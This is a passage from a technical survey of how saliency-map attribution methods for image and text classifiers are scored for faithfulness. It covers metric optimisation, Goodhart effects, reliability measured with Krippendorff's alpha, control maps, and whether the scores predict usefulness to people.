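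Concentration is weak evidence of faithfulness. In Walker and colleagues' ImageNet tests with a ResNet101, MAS consistently ranked Guided Backpropagation above left Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, but there are reasons to doubt that Guided Backpropagation's maps are faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. This should change a map that explains what the network learned, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed much the same while the higher layers were randomised. The maps also hardly depend on the class being explained, as the photograph of a cat and a dog showed. They resemble a drawing of the edges in the photograph, which can be sharp whatever the model has learned.

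They also tested how much MAS scores change when a map is damaged. Adding a constant had no effect on the older scores, as the proof requires, but changed the MAS scores substantially. Adding noise also changed the MAS scores more than the older ones in every comparison, though only slightly for insertion on ImageNet with the ResNet101 (14.65 against 14.17). A large change in score is useful when the damage makes the map worse. Noise usually does, but a constant does so only if readers take zero on the map to mean "no effect".

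The MAS insertion score can also favor the less faithful map when evidence is redundant. In the earlier photograph of two cats, either cat is enough for the full score. A map that gives both cats nearly equal values has a density response of 0, 0.5 and 1, while the model response is 0, 1 and 1, so its MAS insertion score is 0.50. A map that gives everything to one cat and nothing to the other scores 0.75, although the cats matter equally to the model.

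### Searching for the winning order

An attribution method has an advantage when it alters the input in the same way as the test, and the advantage is greatest when the method and the test perform the same computation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give an example from text classification. One common test removes one word at a time and correlates the drops in the model's score with the explanation's values. Occlusion uses those same drops as its values, so it scores 1.000 by definition, while LIME scores 0.527. But on comprehensiveness, averaged over every number of removed words, occlusion came fifth of six methods.

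When a test removes many words, no formula gives the highest-scoring order, but a search can look for it. Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target, which equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, or the symmetric relevance gain. Their sentences averaged 19 words, and a sentence of that length has about $10^{17}$ possible orders, too many to try. But each measurement depends only on which words have been removed so far, so a beam search can build the order one word at a time, keeping the best few partial orders at each step.

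Keeping several candidates helps when evidence is redundant. In the earlier four-patch example, removing any single patch leaves the model's score at 0.9, so a search for a good deletion order has no basis for choosing the first patch. If the search keeps all four options, it finds at the next step that the face and one half of the body should go first.

With 100 candidates, the search scored 0.720 on a sentiment classifier, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, and 0.006 for random explanations. It took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. When the search kept only one candidate, it scored 0.697 and took 0.4 seconds.

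Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied a greedy search to images. They use an existing saliency map to group patches into regions, then repeatedly add the region that most increases a sum of four terms:

- how confident the model is on the selected regions
- how different those regions are from one another
- how closely their features resemble those of the target
- how far the rest of the image is from the target once they are gone

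The last two terms of the sum measure almost the same things as the insertion and deletion scores, but they use internal features instead of the class probability.

The method's greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible sum if that sum is submodular, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already in the set. Evidence that works only in combination violates this condition, because the second piece adds more than the first. The proof avoids this case by assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation.

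The search improved both scores for all six methods listed in the main results, on all three datasets. These are some of the scores for Celeb-A, a collection of faces:

| Starting map | Deletion, before | Deletion, after | Insertion, before | Insertion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2865 | 0.1549 | 0.3721 | 0.4927 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1453 | 0.1254 | 0.4632 | 0.5465 |
| RISE | 0.1444 | 0.1264 | 0.5703 | 0.5719 |
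| HSIC-Attribution | 0.1151 | 0.1054 | 0.5692 | 0.5752 |

Grad-CAM gained the most, and the gaps between the methods shrank. Much of the final score therefore comes from the search rather than the method named in the row.

In one check, Chen and colleagues started from HSIC-Attribution's map and used only the term for how different the regions are, which doesn't refer to the target class. They still got 0.1211 on deletion and 0.5615 on insertion. The starting map had already grouped the patches by importance, which probably helped, but a method can evidently get close to the winning score without searching for evidence of the class.

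Searches also differ in how many times they run the model, so a better score may just reflect more computation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores alongside the number of model runs used to choose regions, excluding runs used for scoring. Readers can then compare searches that use the same number of runs.

### Training on the score

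A search has to start again for every image. Training a network to produce high-scoring maps avoids this, but the scores don't give the training anything to follow. A tiny change in a map's values usually leaves the order and the score unchanged, and occasionally makes two pixels swap places and the score jump. The usual solution is to replace pixels partially. With $\phi_j$ as the map's value at pixel $j$ and $t_s$ as the cut-off for the top $s$ pixels, the pixel's weight becomes

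$$r_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T(\phi_j - t_s)}}$$

A pixel far above the cut-off gets a weight near 1, a pixel at the cut-off gets 0.5, and a pixel far below it gets nearly 0. A larger $T$ makes the transition sharper.

This formula comes from *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023), which uses it to change the model instead of the map. Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned a classifier both to predict correctly and to make its LIME or Grad-CAM maps score well on insertion and deletion. Both of Grad-CAM's scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier's accuracy could stay comparable.

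The maps also improved on sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in confidence with the sum of their saliency values. Yoshikawa and Iwata take this as a sign against overfitting to the two scores. It is some evidence, but sensitivity-n also depends on how the model reacts to masked pixels, and the model had been fine-tuned on many masked images. It may have become easier to explain, or it may have learned to respond to masks in ways that raise the scores. Either way, the better scores apply to the fine-tuned model and don't make any map of the original more accurate.

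In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a text model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without altering its predictions or its explanations on normal inputs. This works because shortened texts look unlike ordinary ones, so a model can treat them differently without anyone noticing in normal use. One model can therefore score higher than another without having better explanations.

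Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to produce the maps. They expected that training on single pixels would let this network exploit fine patterns that happen to disrupt the classifier. To prevent this, they ranked square regions instead, randomly varied the grid's size and position, and penalised isolated peaks. The table gives their results for a vision transformer, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. Average drop is the percentage of the class score lost when the image is multiplied by the map, so it depends on the map's values as well as their order.

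| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| Trained network, refined on each image | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5% | 0.547 |
| TIS (removes sets of patches) | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 22.9% | 0.251 |

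The refined version wins on the two scores it trained on and loses narrowly to TIS on average drop. Metric-Driven Attributions, which searches each image for the patch values that maximise the metrics, beats Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion but loses more than twice as much of the class score on average drop. This looks like overfitting to the metrics, though average drop is a poor measure, since a map with a value of 1 everywhere would lose nothing. Schinagl and colleagues report that their advantage held on ROAD and on object outlines, but they still describe insertion and deletion as proxies with known weaknesses.

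In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) aim for a map that is best on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including insertion and deletion. Their theorem concerns a map whose values, summed over any set of features, correlate as well as possible with the effect of removing that set. If such a map exists, it is optimal on all ten metrics. They call it a theoretical ground truth and train a network to approximate it.

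The proof's condition, that a set with a larger effect always has a larger sum, can fail. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example with four features. Removing features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so feature 4 must have a larger value than feature 2. But removing 1 and 4 lowers the score by 13, and removing 1 and 2 lowers it by 14, which requires the opposite, so no map can meet the condition.

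DeepFaith's network scored highest overall on the ten faithfulness metrics across 12 tasks. Guo and colleagues trained it partly on existing maps that they had selected with the same ten metrics, so the result shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

### When optimising the score is legitimate

Zhou and Shah ask why researchers who accept a metric as the measure of a good explanation would use any explanation except the one that maximises it. On this view, a metric and an explanation method are two uses of the same definition of a good explanation, and searching for the maximum is more direct than inventing a heuristic and hoping it scores well.

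The opposing view relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen to a score that was originally valid. Researchers check that the score tracks quality on one set of systems. Others then build new systems mainly to raise the score, and nobody has checked that it still tracks quality on them.

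Zhou and Shah looked for such damage and found little. Deleting words in the order given by the searched explanations flipped the classifier's decision with the fewest deletions, 25.2% of the words against 28.1% for LIME. The searched explanations also still scored best on several metrics after random noise had shuffled the order, which suggests that they didn't depend on a few lucky combinations. But these checks still delete words and measure the same model's response, so they share many of the target metric's faults.

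Zhou and Shah ran a more independent check with planted evidence. They randomised the labels, inserted words or sentences that revealed the new label, and retrained the model, so they knew which words it had to use. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. "One class" means that only texts with one of the two labels received an insertion or replacement.

| Planted evidence | Search | LIME | SHAP |
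|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The search is competitive but no longer clearly ahead. Despite its large lead on the target metric, it is no better at finding the words the model used, except when one class had a planted sentence. Zhou and Shah note that this case closely matches what the metric computes.

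The argument from definition also needs one agreed definition, but Picard and colleagues showed that the best map depends on the replacement value even for a linear model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that "faithful" leaves such choices open, and that people have to justify them from the explanation's purpose and setting. Someone who has justified a test for a particular use can reasonably optimise a map for it. Researchers who adopt the usual settings because others do are using a proxy, and a map built to score well on it needs a separate check.

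### Can the method also support the wrong label?

Chen and colleagues also ran their search on bird photographs that the model had misclassified, to find regions that support the correct species. Starting from HSIC-Attribution's maps, the search raised the highest confidence in the correct species from 0.25 to 0.45 on average. The researchers attribute the mistakes to the regions the search left out.

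Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) treat the same ability as a warning in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. Their network gave a picture a probability of at least 99% for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog", but they optimised a mask for "frog" that got an insertion score of about 0.71 for that label. If the insertion score defined faithfulness, this mask would be a good explanation for a label to which the network had given almost no probability.

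Their test borrows two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Let $p$ be the model's probability for a label on the full image, and $q$ the insertion score of the map for that label, with grey as the replacement. The two scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{\max(q, 0.01)}{p},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{\max(p, 0.001)}{q},\, 1\right)$$

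The constants keep tiny probabilities from dominating. Gupta and colleagues take the lowest value over all labels for each image and average over the images. A good method therefore has to make a map for every label, and the insertion score has to rise and fall with the model's probability. An ordinary insertion test only rewards a high score for the predicted label.

Their worked example is a photograph that the model labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare three masks. Two come from their own method, one with a strong penalty on abrupt changes and one with a weak penalty. The third comes from an earlier method that trains a network to produce masks. For simplicity, they set the two constants to zero and consider only these two labels.

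| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score for "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion score for "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Lowest completeness | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Lowest soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The weak penalty ranks first on the insertion score for the predicted label. It ranks last on soundness because the same procedure makes "desktop computer" look more than twice as likely as the probability the model assigns it.

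The pattern continued on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where weakening the penalty raised the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.80 and lowered soundness from 0.84 to 0.65. This is a reason to smooth masks regardless of how they look to people. Control maps did surprisingly well on the older tests. A plain blob in the middle of the picture, which ignores the model, matched the insertion score of Gupta and colleagues' default method (0.74), but had lower completeness (0.64 against 0.84) and soundness (0.71 against 0.84).

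A method can also score well on soundness by never trying to support a wrong label. The earlier trained network does this by making one mask for the top label and reusing it for every other label. It got 0.84 for soundness, as high as Gupta and colleagues' default. When Gupta and colleagues reused masks in the same way, their soundness rose sharply and their completeness didn't fall. To counter this, they also report the lowest completeness among the labels that the model rejected but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse a mask do badly on this measure.

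A correct mask can also get a low soundness score, because softmax probabilities sum to one and evidence for one class lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the model gives "dog" only 0.13 because the cat is more prominent. A mask that correctly marks the dog hides the cat, so the probability of "dog" may rise to 0.9. The insertion score will then be far above 0.13 and the soundness low, although the mask shows exactly the evidence that the model has for a dog. The desk photograph may be another example, since showing only the computer removes the evidence for "desk". The frog mask is much stronger evidence of a fault, because the network found almost no evidence of a frog in the full picture.

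## Whether the scores are consistent and measure what they claim

People can use a score to choose an attribution method only if the score is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is faithfulness. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are reliable but not valid, and scales whose readings keep changing for the same weight can't be valid.

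Validity is hard to test because nobody has true saliency maps to compare against. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared their curves' rankings with object outlines, but that only checks one stand-in for the truth against another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to create true maps by generating pictures from rules, as in tests of visual reasoning. This worked only for very simple models, and they learned little from it about larger ones. They turned to reliability instead, since an unreliable score can't be valid.

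### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues check whether a score is reliable by adapting a method from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. In the original method, several examiners give a person the same set of tests, and researchers check whether the examiners agree. Here the network takes the place of the person, the attribution methods are the tests, and each image is an examiner. Scoring every method's map for one image gives a ranking of the methods. If the score is reliable, other images should give much the same ranking.

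Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, random ones give about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Suppose three images rank methods A, B and C as follows:

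| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For complete rankings like these, the disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference. Method A's ranks of 1, 1 and 2 form three pairs, with squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. B's squared differences also add up to 2, and C's to 0. The total is 4 over nine pairs, so $D_o$ is 0.44. To get $D_e$, we pool all nine ranks and compare every pair, regardless of method. The squared differences then total 54 over 36 pairs, so $D_e$ is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5, or 0.70. If the third image had reversed the order completely, alpha would have been −0.19.

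### Low agreement on small photographs

Tomsett and colleagues ran this check on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and used an edge detector as a control. They computed the AOPC for removing pixels from the top and from the bottom of the ranking, stopping after 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also computed a faithfulness correlation by changing one pixel at a time and correlating the drop in the model's output with the map's values.

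These are the alphas, with the AOPC measured at 100 pixels:

| Score | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

None of the alpha values is close to 0.65. The best, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which ranks low on most images. Alpha for that score also rose steadily from 0.29 at 20 pixels, so a full deletion curve might be more consistent than one that stops after a tenth of the image. The original softmax information curve can't be checked this way because it pools all the images and gives no ranking for a single one.

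A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed. If Grad-CAM explained pictures of large objects better and Integrated Gradients explained pictures of small ones better, even a perfect score would rank the two methods differently from image to image.

Nor does a low alpha make the average over a dataset unstable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ raters:

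$$\alpha_n \approx \frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

Even with an alpha of only 0.13, the average over 100 images has a reliability of about 0.94, and Tomsett and colleagues found very narrow confidence intervals for their averages. But a low alpha means we can't assume that the method with the best average also gives the best map for the next image, which someone explaining a single decision needs to be able to assume.

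The stable averages also ranked the methods differently depending on how pixels were removed. For removal from the top, gradient times input came first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. For removal from the bottom, gradient times input came last, and the best results came from deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, whose map does not depend on the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that maps like the edge detector's give their lowest values to large blocks of flat colour, and painting the mean colour over those blocks removes little that the network uses.

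They also looked at why DeepSHAP and gradient times input did worse than random removal when the least important pixels were removed first. Both methods produce negative values, so this test starts by removing the pixels that supposedly count against the class. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for the score to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods beat random removal.

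Finally, they checked whether different scores agree about which images have good maps. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the five kinds of map:

| Pair of scores | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation and AOPC, most important first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness correlation and AOPC, least important first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most and least important first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
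| AOPC, most important first, with mean and random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure the same thing. A high AOPC is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are removed first. If the table uses the raw scores, the correlation of 0.77 in the third row therefore means that the two tests disagree, because the images whose maps do best on one tend to do worst on the other. For some images, the class score probably falls quickly whichever pixels are removed, which raises both AOPC scores. By the same reasoning, the small negative values in the second row indicate weak agreement.

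Tomsett and colleagues present these findings as an illustration of what can go wrong, since they tested one network on one dataset. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that the results also depend on whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in the predicted class or the true class, which differ whenever the model is wrong.

### Training that raises alpha

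Gomez and Mouchère used alpha to compare ways of training the network, not to compare scores. Besides the masked images and focal loss described earlier, they tried adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the network. They trained a ResNet-50 in eight ways on each of five datasets, then ranked 12 attribution methods with eight scores on 100 to 200 images per dataset. This is how much alpha changed on average:

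| Change to the training | Change in alpha |
|---|---|
| Masked images | +0.06 |
| Focal loss | +0.03 |
| Adversarial images | −0.01 |
| Masked images and focal loss | +0.07 |
| All three | +0.08 |

Even the largest gain would not raise a score from 0.48 to 0.65. On car photographs, giving masked images a tenth of their full weight in training produced most of the improvement in the insertion score, while the deletion score kept improving up to the full weight. Gomez and Mouchère suggest that a network adapts more easily to blur than to black patches because blur destroys less of the image.

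They also estimated how many images a tester needs to find the same winner 95% of the time. For methods that work by altering the input, such as RISE, masked images and focal loss raised alpha by 0.11, but the share of images needed rose from 70.0% to 75.6%. Adversarial images and focal loss lowered alpha by 0.01 and cut the share to 54.8%. The two measures disagree because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the number of images needed depends on how often the winner comes first. A tester who only wants the best method may gain nothing from a higher alpha.

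### A consistent ranking can still be the wrong one

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) got much higher alphas from a different kind of test. They joined two photographs from the target class and two from other classes into a two-by-two mosaic. Evidence for the target class should lie in the two matching photographs, so precision is the share of a map's positive values that falls there. A map doesn't lose precision for marking the background in a matching photograph, as it would if it were scored against a box around the object.

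They also counted negative values. Sensitivity is the positive share of all the importance in the matching photographs, and specificity is the negative share in the others. These are the alphas on ResNet50 for four methods that produce both kinds of value:

| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
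| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics are consistent enough to help people choose a method, although no single metric is sufficient. The row for the dogs shows why a high alpha isn't enough to establish that a metric helps with that choice. The two breeds share most of their features, so there is little for the maps to separate, and precision ranks the methods inconsistently. Sensitivity still ranks them almost identically every time, with an alpha of 0.98. But a map with no negative values gets a perfect sensitivity wherever its positive values lie, and one of the four methods, B-cos, which uses networks built to produce their own maps, gives almost no negative values. The high alpha therefore probably reflects each method's usual balance of positive and negative values, which has little to do with whether its maps find the right dog.

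The rankings also changed with the metric and the network. B-cos had high precision but a specificity near zero. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 and the fifth best on VGG11. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map marking a single pixel in a matching photograph would get perfect scores while explaining very little.

### Fourteen metrics and three uninformative maps

Control maps test validity more directly because we know they contain no information about the model. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods and three controls with 14 metrics. The controls were random values, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. The researchers tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and one network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

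Six of the metrics, including the deletion score and a version of it that removes patches, are meant to measure faithfulness, but none consistently ranked all three controls low. On ResNet-50, both deletion scores ranked the random map well. Another metric, which checks whether the model's output keeps rising as more important pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

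The random map's good rank is a more serious failure than the central spot's. Earlier experiments showed that scattered pixels can break up a picture whether or not they matter to the prediction. A central spot is a better guess than random pixels because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and it may sometimes mark better pixels than a noisy gradient map.

Stassin and colleagues compared the metrics' rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of maps that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two measures of a map's simplicity agreed almost perfectly, with taus from 0.94 to 1.00. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three set-ups, but a moderate correlation over only 12 maps can easily miss significance, which weakens the evidence that these metrics disagree.

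Changing the replacement value gave a clearer result. The study compared black, white and two kinds of random value. With the pixel-by-pixel deletion score, the tau between rankings from two replacements was sometimes below 0.2. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, it stayed above 0.85 for every pair. Removing patches may therefore give steadier rankings, but the patch version still gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. The study didn't include the insertion score or the softmax information curve.

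### Broken scores or different questions?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover concluded in 2025 that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega quote this conclusion in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and offer another explanation for such results. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement that each metric completes differently.

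They write a faithfulness score for an explanation $e$ of an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

The first choice, $\nu$, determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ determines how to judge the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ determines how to combine the judgements. For the insertion score, the altered inputs are the partly revealed pictures, the judgement is the target class score, and the combination is an average. The AOPC uses partly removed pictures and measures the fall in the score. The faithfulness correlation pairs each fall with the map's values and computes the correlation across the pairs. ROAR doesn't fit the formula, because it changes the model as well as the input.

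Two reasonable choices can then rank the same maps in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with the earlier four-feature example, where the full score is 20. One of their metrics, infidelity, measures how badly a map's values predict the falls in the score when features are removed. Here it covers only single-feature removals, which lower the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The other two metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, depend only on each map's two highest-ranked features.

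| Map's values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map scores best on one of the three tests. The first map gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features are a poor choice for the other two tests. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, because each can substitute for the other, but removing both eliminates almost the whole score. Infidelity, like Magnitude Aligned Scoring, depends on a map's values and not only on their order.

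Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics define different quantities, so measuring each one more precisely wouldn't make them agree. They therefore reject the view that the metrics are imperfect measurements of a single quantity. They also reject the view that the disagreement comes from different ideas of what faithfulness is, because all the metrics they reconstruct judge an explanation by the model's outputs on altered inputs. On their view, the intended use has to justify the choice of metric.

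Their example is the notice of principal reasons that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries would.

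A notice meant to help people improve their applications arguably should mention them. But removing one factor at a time isn't always the right rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so both would get zero. The legal setting supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but it doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together.

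This account explains disagreements between insertion and deletion well, since people can have good reasons to ask what is sufficient or what is necessary. They also occur in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a method that intervenes on image regions did best on deletion, while a gradient method did best on insertion. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, so the researchers don't rank methods by it alone.

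This argument is weaker for the replacement value. On a wafer map, black means "outside the wafer", so filling pixels with black has a definite meaning. For an ordinary photograph, hardly anyone has a purpose that calls for white instead of black, so a ranking that changes between them looks more like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice can reflect a difference in purpose or introduce measurement error, depending on the setting. No purpose would justify ranking random values above a map that reflects the model.

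### Do the scores predict which maps help people?

Even a valid measure of faithfulness might not identify the maps that people can use. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) with 1,150 online participants, 723 of whom are in the three main analyses. Participants saw photographs and the model's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and then guessed its predictions for new photographs without any maps. Each person did three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. Hiding the maps during the test kept them from giving away the answer.

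The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, and the model misclassified half the pictures. Utility is the accuracy of participants who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them, combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means the maps helped, and bold marks a statistically significant gain. The control map highlights eye-catching areas and ignores the model.

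| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Good maps helped people a lot in the first task, but no method helped in the task with foxes. By the last round of the first task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly guessed 84.1% of the model's predictions, compared with 62.9% for those without maps.

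Colin and colleagues then compared utility with the deletion score. The relation was weak and possibly inverse. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues warn that pursuing faithfulness too hard may make explanations less useful, but the evidence for an inverse relation is limited to six methods and two informative tasks. In their summary, they extend the result to faithfulness metrics in general, although deletion is the only one they compared with utility.

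The study shows that a good deletion score is no evidence that a map will help someone predict the model. It doesn't establish whether this is because faithful maps fail to help people or because the deletion score fails to measure faithfulness. Either could produce the same result, since the score can favour scattered pixels, which are hard to read.

They also measured how complex the maps were by compressing them as JPEG files. In the husky task, the methods with the simplest maps helped most, but the leaf task gave no clear result. This slightly supports Kapishnikov and colleagues' view that people read compact maps more easily, though the softmax information curve measures the file size of the partly sharpened photograph, not the map.

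Neither the deletion score nor complexity explained why the maps failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues found a better candidate explanation in the visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions. For the foxes, these regions looked very similar under every method. A map can show that the model used the ears, but not whether it relied on their shape, colour or size.

### Telling one class from a similar one

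*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) objects that insertion and deletion leave out a comparison people often want. Someone who asks why a model said "husky" may want to know why it didn't choose another breed, but the tests measure only the score for "husky".

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for husky and 0.2 for Shih Tzu. Removing the pixels marked by one map changes these to 0.2 and 0.7. Removing those marked by another changes them to 0.2 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 goes to classes that aren't dogs. The deletion test gives both maps the same reading of 0.2, even though the first marked what separates the two breeds and the second marked what makes the animal look like a dog.

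Elisha and colleagues propose four scores for such comparisons. The simplest starts with a map of the evidence that favours a rival class B over the predicted class A. It removes the top-ranked 10% to 90% of that map's pixels and measures the area under the gap between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pixels removed, not Krippendorff's alpha, and higher is better. The other three scores use groups of classes, so that a map can also explain "why a car?" or "why a car and not a truck?".

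The score has its own weakness because the formula doesn't subtract the lead that class A has from the start. In the husky example, a map that marks only empty sky could keep the gap at 0.5 until no sky is left to mark. Scoring a random map would show how much of each score comes from this lead, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

The new score changed the ranking only slightly. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Iterated Integrated Attributions came first on both deletion and the new score. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM swapped second and third place, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients swapped the last two. The researchers adapted the methods to produce contrastive maps, so the two tests used different maps, and the similar rankings don't show that deletion already measures contrast.

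Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the winning method. It came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive score, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues call this inconsistent with how focused the method's maps look, and take it as a sign that CDROP is flawed. They may be right, but judging a score by whether it ranks a favoured method first assumes that the method is best, which is what the score is supposed to test.

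## Using the scores to compare attribution methods

Papers on attribution methods usually support a new method with a table of scores, one row per method and the best result in bold. The 2021 paper on Guided Integrated Gradients contains a typical example. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed SIC scores for three networks on ImageNet and for one on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs. These are most of the results for the two ResNet columns:

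| Map | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.405 | 0.537 |
| Gradient | 0.510 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0.550 | 0.634 |
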